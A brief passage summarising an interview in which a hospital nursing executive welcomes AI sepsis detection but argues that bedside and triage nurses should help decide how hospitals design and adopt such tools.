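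Nurses also want a say before a hospital switches a system on. In an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise was optimistic about software that detects sepsis from gradual changes, but he worried that developers design tools without nurses and then give them to nurses as extra work. He wants any hospital redesigning its emergency department to involve a working triage nurse, since a specialist in nursing software may not know what the job is like.
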